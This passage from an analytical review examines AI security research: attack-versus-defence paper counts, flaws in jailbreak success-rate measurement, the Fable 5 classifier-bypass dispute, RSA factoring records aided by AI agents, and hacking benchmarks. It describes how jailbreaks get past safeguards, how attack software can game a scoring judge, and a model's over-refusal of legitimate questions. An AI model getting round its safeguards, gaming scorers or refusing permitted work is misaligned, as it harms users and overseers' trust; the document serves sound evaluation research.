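Eykholt and colleagues argue that the broken defences also made reviewers suspicious of all new defences, so that they demanded near-perfection from defence papers while holding attack papers to a lower standard. Their example is a 2023 attack paper about hiding improper access to hospital records. Even in the paper's limited-knowledge scenario, the attacker needed to know about 30% of a week's requests for records, or nearly 25,000, whereas a doctor seeing 20 patients a day would observe about 140. Eykholt and colleagues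 chose this example to make their case, so it does not show how often reviewers are this lenient.

### Counting attack and defence papers

If reviewers do favour attacks, the published literature might contain more attack papers than defence papers. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy by their main contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In a separate set of surveys, the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1. Attack papers began to outnumber defence papers in about 2016, and the gap was largest in 2021. It appeared to narrow after 2022, but this may be because reviews take years to write and cite few recent papers.

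The overall ratio conceals large differences between conferences:

| Where the cited papers appeared | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| **Security conferences** | |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | 1.95 |
| **Computer vision conferences** | |
| ECCV | 17.00 |
| ICCV | 10.00 |
| CVPR | 4.64 |
| **General AI and machine learning conferences** | |
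| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| AAAI | 0.71 |

The figures for security conferences agree with an independent count. Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 relevant papers at the same four conferences from 2019 to 2021 and found that 72% concerned attacks and 28% defences, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1. This ratio does not depend on which papers a reviewer chose to cite. The computer vision ratios are less reliable, since a ratio of exactly 17 probably comes from very few defence papers.

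NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine learning conferences, had more defence papers than attack papers. Across all AI conferences, including those in computer vision, Zhang counted nearly as many defence papers (297) as attack papers (332). The imbalance towards attacks is therefore mainly in security and computer vision, not in machine learning as a whole.

Zhang offers several explanations for the imbalance between attack and defence papers. One new weakness is enough for an attack paper, and every new model provides another target. An attack may need to work on only one model under favourable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defence to work on many models, resist attackers who adapt to it, and preserve speed and accuracy. Defences can also interfere with one another, may require changes to hardware, and lose credibility when someone breaks them. Companies have reasons to keep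 their defences secret, so the public literature may understate what protects real systems.

### What the counts can show about incentives

These explanations are plausible, but the paper counts are a weak test of them because they depend heavily on which reviews Zhang chose. A review of one class of attacks cited 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while a review of defences with mathematical guarantees cited 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Before Zhang removed duplicates, the 16 reviews together cited 1.40 attack papers for every defence paper. Leaving out the attack review lowers this ratio to 1.10, and leaving out the defence review instead raises it to 1.92.

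Zhang could calculate a ratio for only 15 of the additional surveys, and the average of 2.15 is the mean of those ratios. This method gives extra weight to attack-heavy surveys. Two surveys with ratios of 5 to 1 and 1 to 5 would average 2.6, even if together they cited equal numbers of attacks and defences. Adding up the papers in the same 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, a lower ratio of 1.68 to 1.

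The attack-to-defence ratio also depends on how papers are labelled. Some people use software or disguises to stop facial recognition from identifying them. Zhang counts research on these methods as attack research because they defeat a recognition system. That is consistent, but someone avoiding surveillance would call them a defence, much like adding noise to recordings to protect against voice cloning. The review of anti-facial-recognition methods cited 48 attack papers and 13 defence papers. Swapping those labels would reduce the ratio across the 16 reviews from 1.40 to 1.26, before removing duplicates.

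Even a perfect count would not show how the field rewards each kind of work. Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, but the defence's developer must show that no attack can succeed. Attacks may therefore be quicker to produce, in which case more of them would appear even if reviewers treated both sides equally. A large number of attack papers also does not necessarily mean wasted effort, because each serious defence needs independent tests.

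Zhang considers whether a young field needs to map its threats before it can build good defences, and replies that the gap persisted and widened as the field grew. But this gap is a difference in the number of papers, which can widen just because the field publishes more. If a field publishes 12 attacks and 10 defences one year and 120 and 100 a few years later, the gap has grown tenfold while the ratio has stayed the same.

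Acceptance rates would be better evidence than the count of attack papers. If reviewers rejected defence papers more often than attack papers of similar quality, that would support the claim about incentives. Testing this would require data on rejected papers, which the published literature leaves out.

A majority of defence papers doesn't guarantee security either. ICLR has slightly more defence papers than attack papers in Zhang's count, and it accepted the nine defences tested in 2018. Seven of those depended on disrupted calculations, but they would still count as seven defence papers, while the study that exposed them would count as one attack paper.

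## Jailbreak success rates in language model research

Jailbreaks are harder to score than attacks on image classifiers because there is no correct label to check the language model's response against. A person or program has to judge whether the attack worked. Papers still reduce the results to one percentage, the attack success rate, and use it to rank both attacks and models.

### How researchers produce the number

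An attack success rate depends on four choices:

- a set of forbidden requests, commonly 100 to 500 of them;
- a target model, with particular settings;
- the number of attempts allowed on each request;
- a judge, usually another AI model, that decides which responses count as successes.

Some researchers make one attempt per request and report the share that succeed. Others make many and count a request as a success if any attempt works. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

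1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − *p*, so (1 − *p*)ᵏ is the chance that all *k* of them fail.

| Chance per attempt | After 10 tries | After 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |

If a jailbreak succeeds on 1% of independent attempts, a paper can correctly report its attack success rate as 1% per attempt or as 63% for at least one success in 100 attempts.

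Readers can't convert a single-try success rate into a ten-try rate, because the chance of compliance can vary between requests. Suppose two models each comply with 20% of requests on a single try. The first always complies with the same 20 requests out of 100. The second has an independent 20% chance of complying with any request on each try. After ten tries, the first model's rate is still 20%, while the second's is about 89%.

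### Comparing one try with 392

Published comparisons have mixed the two kinds of count. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper that reported its own method as more effective than GCG, a well-known automated attack, with success rates of 89% and 31% against the same Llama 2 model from Meta. But the new method got 392 responses to each request, from which scoring software picked the most promising one for the judge, while GCG got only one response. With 392 tries, even a method with a 1% chance of success per response will succeed at least once 98% of the time.

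Chouldechova and colleagues compared this to a medical trial that measures survival after two years for the new drug and after three years for the old one. They then reran part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, collecting 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings. The single-response success rate stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings. The best-of-49 rate rose under some of them because more requests had a small chance of success, as in the second of the two imaginary models. The earlier paper had concluded that the settings themselves made the models more vulnerable.

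Chouldechova and colleagues also checked a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. The comparison gave each method about 50 tries per request but tried the unaltered requests, its baseline, only once. When the researchers also gave the unaltered requests 50 tries, at a setting suited to repetition, the requests succeeded 83% of the time against one of the models that the comparison had rated safest. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% against that model, and most of the others less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the methods' apparent success may have come from repeated tries rather than from their design.

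### Harmless requests and unreliable judges

Some requests labelled "forbidden" in that comparison were allowed. With no attack, the models complied with between 31% and 52% of its 160 requests on the first try. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Yet the comparison had reported success rates above 80% in this category as evidence that attacks could overcome OpenAI's prohibition.

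Judges introduce a different error. If *α* is the true share of harmful responses, the average reported rate is:

reported rate = (share of harmful responses caught × *α*) + (share of harmless responses wrongly flagged × (1 − *α*))

In an example from the same paper, half of the responses from each of two models are truly harmful, and the judge is right 80% of the time about both models. The models still get different scores, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake:

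| | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses wrongly flagged | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Model Y | 90% | 30% | 60% |

Repeated attempts make false alarms much worse. Suppose an attack never works, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. By the formula for repeated attempts, the attack will appear to succeed on 63% of requests after 100 tries. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that researchers who use many attempts check the supposed successes by hand.

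Beyer and colleagues also ran two popular judges on 5.27 million responses, and the resulting success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. Newer judges also disagree. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) had five recent models from five companies judge the same 6,840 attempts, which a scoring program had already flagged as successes. One judge classified 20.0% of them as harmful, while the other four classified between 58.3% and 66.5% that way. Franco counted a success only when at least four of the five agreed, a cautious rule that treats every target alike. A different panel could still have produced quite different percentages.

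In some of these attacks, the attacking software also used the first scoring program's ratings of responses to decide what to try next. The score then worked much like a reward, although nobody was training a model on it. The panel upheld 93.8% of the claimed successes in one such campaign and only 15.5% in another. Goodhart's law would predict the lower figure if the software had partly learned to get high scores without real successes, but a lenient scorer could also explain it.

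### Small samples and small details

Even with a perfect judge, many test sets are too small to establish the differences that papers report. Some papers have used as few as 40 requests. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Another attack that scores 55% on the same number of requests may be no better.

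Technical details that papers often leave out can matter just as much. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one small Llama model with several reasonable set-ups, varying details such as the conversation format and the model's numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, but fell to 47% when they left out the standing instructions that normally accompany a conversation. A researcher who reran a competitor's attack with a slightly different set-up could easily create or erase a ten-point lead.

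They recommend using larger sets of requests, giving the attacks being compared equal budgets, using several judges, and checking about 100 responses by hand. Papers on defences should also report how often the model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Chouldechova and colleagues add that researchers should first define the attacker and the harm, and report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack.

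Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own proposals. Attacks on language models are expensive to run, and small test sets let university researchers try out ideas quickly. If an attack raises the success rate from 5% to 90%, 50 requests are plenty. They also note that image generation advanced rapidly despite much-criticised metrics. These are good reasons to tolerate rough numbers when an effect is large, but not when a paper's main result is a gain of five percentage points.

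### Rando's case against another jailbreak paper

Javier Rando of ETH Zurich published the blog post *Do not write that jailbreak paper* at the ICLR conference in 2025. Rando argued that researchers had turned jailbreaks into "a new sort of ImageNet competition", in which they pursued slightly higher attack success rates instead of a better understanding of why models fail.

Rando treats a model's refusal as a security feature and a jailbreak as a tool for testing it. The early papers were valuable by that standard because they showed that refusals were easy to overcome, and later that software could find jailbreaks automatically. He describes a typical newer paper as taking a model that everyone knows is vulnerable to one method and gaining 5% with a variation on it. He argues that such gains teach little, and his best evidence is that researchers still tested defences with the original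 GCG attack, not with its slightly improved successors.

He contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, a programming error that lets an attacker overwrite a computer's memory. He writes that the influential work after the classic paper on exploiting them found fundamentally different ways to exploit the error, or ways to protect against it, and that academics did not produce hundreds more papers on minor variants.

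Rando proposed that a jailbreak paper at a main conference should:

- reveal a weakness in a model or defence that is supposed to be robust, using requests that its developers' policies actually forbid;
- avoid minor variations on known weaknesses, including small changes that get around the latest patch;
- explore new threats as models change, for example when they begin to handle images or act as agents.

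The first criterion would rule out tests based on questions about dating apps. It would still allow work like the 2018 study that broke published defences for image classifiers, because that study tested specific security claims.

Rando later added replies he had received from colleagues. Some said that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help decide. Others said that incremental papers train people and build a community that may eventually make a breakthrough. He largely agreed, but thought that researchers should, whenever possible, choose problems where their work might make more of a difference. A third group pointed out that AI systems were getting safer. Rando accepted this, but attributed most of the improvement to closed commercial products with many layers of protection. He wrote that a determined attacker could still break every system,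 and that closed products made it harder for scientists to measure progress on the underlying problem.

The post contains no count of incremental papers and no interviews about why people wrote them, so its claim about motives is an experienced researcher's opinion. The measurement studies lend it some support, because competing over small gains makes little sense when the choice of judge or prompt format can change the result by more than the gain. They also show researchers counting successes more generously for their own method than for a rival's, which could reflect competition or just carelessness.

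*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, by Rando, Zhang and two colleagues, extends the argument to the whole field. They note that a decade of work had not solved even the toy problem of tiny changes to images, and argue that language models make matters worse in three ways.

The problem is harder to define for language models than for images because attackers can type anything, with no equivalent of the limit on pixel changes, and because people disagree about which outputs are harmful. A human judge without expert knowledge may be unable to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. The problem is also harder to solve. Software could reliably find the worst change to an image, but in 2025 people still beat software at finding the worst prompt, so defenders lacked a dependable automatic test. Evaluation is harder too, partly because companies change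 their models without announcing it, and partly because a developer could use a benchmark's own judge as a filter, block whatever it flags, and get a perfect score by definition.

Rando and colleagues note the objection that the field only looks worse because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. They suggest that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge it accordingly. One clear demonstration of serious harm can be enough to expose a vulnerability, without a success rate. For scientific understanding, they want narrower problems that researchers can define precisely.

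### How developers and testers measured resistance

By 2026 AI companies were publishing jailbreak test results themselves, usually in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusal rates, for which a higher number is better, are equivalent to attack success rates of 8.5% and 41%.

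OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains why such comparisons need care. OpenAI built one fixed set of jailbreaks with attack software that had targeted its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. To reduce the risk that Astra had simply learned the test, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker whose output it had not used in training. It also ran these tests without the extra safeguards its products add, so the results describe only one layer of the defence.

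A second test in the system card more closely resembles a persistent attacker. Software converses with the model and adapts to its answers, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the model passes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that failed 8.5% of the time on every attempt would pass a ten-attempt test only 41% of the time.

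Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, measures effort instead. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of forbidden requests, for two models released six months apart. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed rose from minutes to several hours, but every system the institute tested was still vulnerable. Effort is easier to interpret than a percentage, though it depends on the testers' skill and the subject of the request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's tests of leading models, Davies said that companies had hardened their models against only some kinds of misuse, and that jailbreaks for other requests still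 took about ten minutes.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) is an independent comparison of four leading models by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five dangerous areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known methods, then 500 guided by experts.

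| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 guided by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Measuring cost in dollars accounts for unequal numbers of tries, because each try adds to the total. The 75% threshold also makes it harder for a few lucky responses to count as a success. The leaderboard complicates Rando's argument, since Timm and colleagues assembled most of their methods from papers, public code and online forums, including the kind of work he thought had little value. However, they took the underlying ideas rather than the exact wording, which companies tend to patch.

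A zero in that table doesn't rule out successful attacks, because no successes in 1,000 random trials is compatible with a true rate of about three in 1,000. More importantly, Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and Franco's study suggests that these matter most. Against Claude Fable 5, Franco confirmed only 17 successes in 46,956 attempts with fixed methods, but 393 in 7,826 automated adaptive searches. The studies also used different requests. Franco's covered ten broad categories, including copyright and medical advice, and a single harmful answer was enough to count as a success, so the results don't contradict each other.

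Success rates can be hard to compare even within one careful study, as Franco's ranking of models shows. On the two kinds of attack used against all three targets, the success rate was 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1. Franco had switched to a newer attacking model before testing Fable 5.1, so its higher rate may partly reflect the change of attacker. Franco acknowledges that the ranking compares pairs of attackers and targets.

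Success rates also depend on the denominator. In the adaptive searches, the success rate was 8.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. When Franco counted only the prompts that each model answered, the rates were 10.1% and 9.7%. Fable 5's advantage came mostly from declining to reply. That helps a company worried about misuse, but a customer with a legitimate question may see it as a fault.

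### Whether the Fable 5 jailbreak was a security failure

Fable 5 became the subject of a much more public argument about what counts as a success. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, a version for selected cybersecurity defenders that has fewer safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that look dangerous.

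Within days, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots and announced that they had overcome the restrictions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that this was no jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only public information. In its view, a true jailbreak had to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Most research papers use a much looser definition, which would normally include persuading a model to continue after it has refused.

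A separate report by Amazon researchers had larger consequences. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

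That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the finding as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The demonstration Anthropic had seen identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. No tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product, no leading company could release a new model.

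Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who created Microsoft's first programme to pay outsiders for finding bugs. She wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave the models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and the researchers then did several steps by hand to produce scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argued that this was "not a guardrail bypass" because defenders need exactly this help every day, and predicted that any attempt to block it would make the model worse at defence.

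Anthropic's account had changed slightly by the time the government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disclosed that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The company called the episode a borderline case because it had set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and the reported method had got past the classifiers only within that margin, without reaching anything dangerous.

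Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the method more than 99% of the time. Moussouris was therefore wrong to say that nobody could block the behaviour in any meaningful way, at least for this method. She was right about the drawback, because the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Most of the disagreement was about definitions. Fable 5 did something its safeguards normally blocked. This was a small safeguard failure, and a researcher calculating an attack success rate would have counted it as a successful attack. On the published evidence, it gave attackers nothing they could not already get from weaker models.

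Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic's side. Anthropic ran the comparison with other models and chose the outside expert, although she told *The Atlantic* that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic also reported that government testers considered both its old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The controls ended after Anthropic had changed the safeguards, so their end doesn't settle the matter either.

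In July, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale for rating such findings, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors consider how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 regardless of the other factors. The Amazon finding would presumably get a 0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right.

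A severity rating corrects the main fault of a success rate, which gives a recipe for a weapon and a tip about dating apps the same weight. But the rating depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that makes a model find the software flaw Log4Shell. In December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, this would have been serious, but today it would rate 0. By the same logic, jailbreaks of a company's model become less severe whenever a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. Assessors may raise a rating that seems too low but may not lower one, so their main chance to be lenient is when they first judge what existing tools can do.

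## Code-breaking records and hacking benchmarks

In March 1991 RSA Data Security, a company that sold encryption products, published a list of large numbers and began offering cash to anyone who could break them into their prime factors, which was a way of attacking the mathematics behind its products. Researchers still compete to factor the numbers on that list, and in September 2026 two engineers set new records with the help of AI coding agents. Developers of language models publish scores on hacking tests. Factoring records and hacking scores both rank attacks, but defenders can learn much more about how safe they are from a factoring record than from a hacking score.

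### Why a company wanted its own product attacked

RSA is a method of encrypting and signing messages. A user picks two large primes, *p* and *q*, keeps them secret, and publishes their product, *N*, along with another number, *e*. The private key is a number *d* chosen so that:

*e* × *d* = 1 + a multiple of (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1)

With the primes 5 and 11, *N* is 55 and (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) is 40. If *e* is 3, *d* can be 27, because 3 × 27 = 81, which is one more than a multiple of 40. A stranger who wants to send the number 2 raises it to the power 3 and sends 8. The owner raises 8 to the power 27, divides by 55, and gets the remainder 2. Anyone who can factor 55 can work out *d* and do the same. Real keys are safe from this attack only because nobody can factor a product hundreds of digits long in a reasonable time.

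Kaliski (1991) announced the contest for the company in *RSA Factoring Challenge*. He wrote that it would encourage research on factoring and that the results would help customers "achieve the level of security they desire". The numbers to be factored had 100 to 500 digits and resembled those in real keys.

The prizes focused effort on numbers at the limit of what people could factor. Each quarter, whoever had factored the smallest of the newly solved numbers won the first prize of at least $1,000. Kaliski also encouraged entrants to report their method and computing time, so that others could judge how quickly factoring was improving. Kaliski (2005) recalls in *RSA factoring challenge* that the company later added a 512-bit number because keys of that length were popular. Researchers factored it in 1999.

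MathWorld, a mathematics reference site, notes that the contest can help users choose a key length. To do this, an engineer starts with the cost of a known record and estimates how much harder a longer key would be. For the number field sieve, the method behind recent records, the work grows roughly as:

work ≈ exp[(64/9)^(1/3) × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)]

The engineer then leaves a margin for faster computers and better methods. Cryptographers often express the result as a security level. *New RSA number factored* gives an 862-bit RSA key a level of 74 bits, meaning breaking it takes about as much work as trying all 2⁷⁴ keys of an ordinary cipher.

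### The records of 2026

The contest closed in 2007, but people kept working on the list. The names are confusing because some are based on the number of decimal digits and others on the number of bits.

| Number | Length | Date | Who factored it | Reported computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | Six academic researchers | 2,700 core-years on ordinary processors |
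| RSA-260 | 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | Eric Lu of Cognition | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | Stephen Weis of Anthropic | 30 GPU-years |

The 2020 figure comes from Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), and the later figures come from *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks threats to RSA. A year on a GPU, the kind of chip that companies use to train AI, is not comparable with a year on an ordinary processor core.

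AI's role in the first 2026 record was initially unclear. A day after the announcement, Hall wrote in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Lu did not seem to have used AI. Later accounts, such as kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credited AI agents and GPUs. Weis used Anthropic's model Claude.

The agents helped adapt existing open-source software to GPUs, but they did not discover a faster factoring algorithm. *Is RSA broken?* describes the adaptation as faster engineering rather than a mathematical break. Emmanuel Thomé, one of the researchers behind the 2020 record, told Hall that factoring RSA-260 should take about three times as much computation as RSA-250. The formula gives a ratio of about 2.6, so the record would not have surprised anyone using the formula to choose a key length.

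The same website extrapolates from Weis's result to longer keys. Multiplying its ratios by 30 GPU-years gives these rough costs:

| Key length | Work compared with RSA-896 | Rough cost in GPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| 928 bits | 2.4 times | 72 |
| 1,024 bits | 30 times | 900 |
| 1,536 bits | 3 million times | 90 million |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion times | 1 trillion |

Weis used up to 2,048 GPUs. If the 900 GPU-years of work for a 1,024-bit key divided perfectly among that many, it would take a little over five months. Lu valued his 13.5 GPU-years at about $400,000, and at that rate the key would cost about $27 million to break. The true cost could be well above or below that, because the formula leaves out memory limits and a late stage of the calculation that is hard to spread across many machines.

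*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) covered the second record. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys were now vulnerable to many organisations with fleets of data-centre GPUs. The estimate of 900 GPU-years supports his claim. Cryptographers had long agreed that a machine costing well under a billion dollars could break such a key in a year, so the main change in 2026 was that more organisations could afford to do it.

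### Whether the factoring records helped defenders

Attacks on the contest's targets were useful to people who relied on RSA because the targets protected no real data, the results indicated the safety margin of the keys in use, and users could switch to longer keys if that margin became too small.

RSA Data Security made the challenge numbers for the contest on a computer without a network connection, then destroyed the hard drive, so neither 2026 record exposed anyone's messages. Anyone can confirm the records by multiplying two numbers, without the judges that make jailbreak scores so unreliable. But software that factors a challenge number can also factor a real key of the same length. In *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, McPherrin (2026) used the open-source program behind the 2020 record to break a 512-bit key that Netscape's browser had trusted in 1999. That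 key had been out of use for decades, but other people still use short keys.

The safety margin is also easier to interpret than a detector's error rate or an attack success rate. A record of 896 bits means somebody has factored a number that long, and the formula gives a rough estimate of the computation needed for the next record. Defenders can make that estimate only if the computation used for past records is public. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) contains only the number, its two factors and a sentence saying that Weis found them with Claude. The factors prove the result without explaining how to repeat it, but a defender also needs to know that it took 30 GPU-years and not 30,000.

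Factoring records don't measure every danger to RSA, however. In September 2026, researchers forged signatures for a 1,024-bit key without factoring it. *New Attack Against RSA* (Schneier, 2026) reports that this took 1,380 core-years, about half the reported total for factoring the much shorter RSA-250. The attack works only on signatures without the usual formatting, and it doesn't reveal the private key. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that AI agents working with cryptographers had reduced the resources needed for both such forgeries and factoring. Keys of 2,048 bits remained secure.

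Key length also doesn't show how well a computer chose the primes. In 2008 Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, disclosed a fault that had made its keys predictable. On 5 December 2026, robin (2026) reported in *DKIM was introduced at a very unlucky time* that dozens of internet domains were still signing email with trivially weak keys.

Longer keys are harder to break, and the web's security system moved away from 1,024-bit keys more than a decade before the 2026 records, but email has been slower to change. Mail servers use DKIM to sign outgoing messages so that the recipient's server can check which domain sent them. In mid-2024 Andreas Wulf and his team checked a million popular domains and found DKIM records for about 475,000. heise's *Emails* reports that almost half the keys had 1,024 bits or fewer, while *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* reports that most had 1,024 bits. Wulf's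 team then broke a 512-bit key on a rented server for about €8 and used it to send a forged email.

Replacing a DKIM key is not difficult. SIDN's *Outdated DKIM keys are easy to crack* advises domain operators to generate and publish a new key, preferably of 2,048 bits. But the DKIM standard discourages 1,024-bit keys without forbidding them, and an operator whose email arrives normally may see no reason to replace one.

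DNSSEC, the system that signs internet address records, shows that old infrastructure can change. It once relied heavily on 1,024-bit RSA, but a message in the mailing-list discussion *FATT Chance* reports that only about 0.2% of signed domains still have a key-signing key of that length. That figure doesn't cover the domains' other keys, which the key-signing keys authenticate.

The 1999 record is a useful precedent for the delay. In March 1999, Netscape began shipping the 512-bit key that McPherrin later broke. Researchers factored a number of the same length that August, but Netscape didn't remove the key until 2002. Replacing a key also doesn't protect encrypted messages that somebody copied while the old one was in use.

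The records still left most defenders better off, because people using 2,048-bit keys learned that their margin was large and those using 1,024-bit keys got a public warning. But defenders learned little new about their margin when Lu factored RSA-270 in November 2026, because that number has 895 bits, one fewer than Weis's.

Longer RSA keys are only a temporary solution, since a large quantum computer could factor them efficiently. *Is RSA broken?* reports that the US standards agency plans to discourage the use of RSA after 2030 and disallow it after 2035. Some of the replacement algorithms are based on the lattice problems that AI models also began to attack in late 2026.

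### Hacking benchmarks for language models

*Is RSA broken?* also invites AI agents to crack eight deliberately flawed keys, and nobody had cracked any by 1 December. This challenge is a small hacking benchmark, in which a program gives an AI agent a security problem and checks whether the agent has solved it.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues at Stanford introduced *Cybench* in 2024. It contains 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which human teams break into specially built systems to find a hidden piece of text. The best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks without hints. None of the models solved a task that had taken the fastest human team longer than 11 minutes. The researchers wanted to help policymakers and developers measure the risk from AI agents that can hack, and to explore the agents' defensive use in penetration testing, where a company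 pays people to look for weaknesses in its systems.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2025) is closer to real attacks. It has 1,507 tasks based on past flaws in 188 software projects. An agent receives a description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The benchmark runs the input on both the unrepaired and repaired versions, and counts a success only if the flaw is triggered in the unrepaired one alone. In the first published results, the best combination of model and agent software succeeded on 11.9% of tasks.

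Anthropic had used *Cybench* to assess risk in its system cards, but *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) presented the same scores as evidence of a useful skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the *Cybench* tasks it was given when allowed ten attempts at each, compared with 35.9% for a model released in February of that year. On *CyberGym*, Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.9% with a spending limit of $2 per task and 66.7% with 30 attempts. As with jailbreaks, the number of attempts can affect results more than the choice between two models.

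By spring 2026, *CyberGym* had become a selling point:

| Announcement | Model | *CyberGym* score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* | Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% |
| Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, for comparison | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6% |
| OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* | GPT-5.5 | 81.8% |

OpenAI listed its result alongside scores for coding, office work and mathematics. A reader would naturally assume that a higher number is better in every row of the table, but in a risk assessment, a higher number for this result would be a reason for stronger safeguards.

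There is also some evidence that developers tried to improve these skills as well as measure them. Anthropic wrote that a small team had worked to make Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and repairing flaws, while avoiding work that clearly favoured attackers, such as writing malware. It did not say that it had trained the model on either benchmark. General improvements in programming probably explain much of the rise too, since an agent that can write code well can often identify where code will fail.

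### Finding flaws in order to repair them

Developers reply that defenders need the same skill. A programmer has to find a flaw before repairing it, and an input that triggers the flaw shows whether the repair worked. *CyberGym* provides some support for this argument, because its agents came across 15 previously unknown flaws in current software, which the researchers could report.

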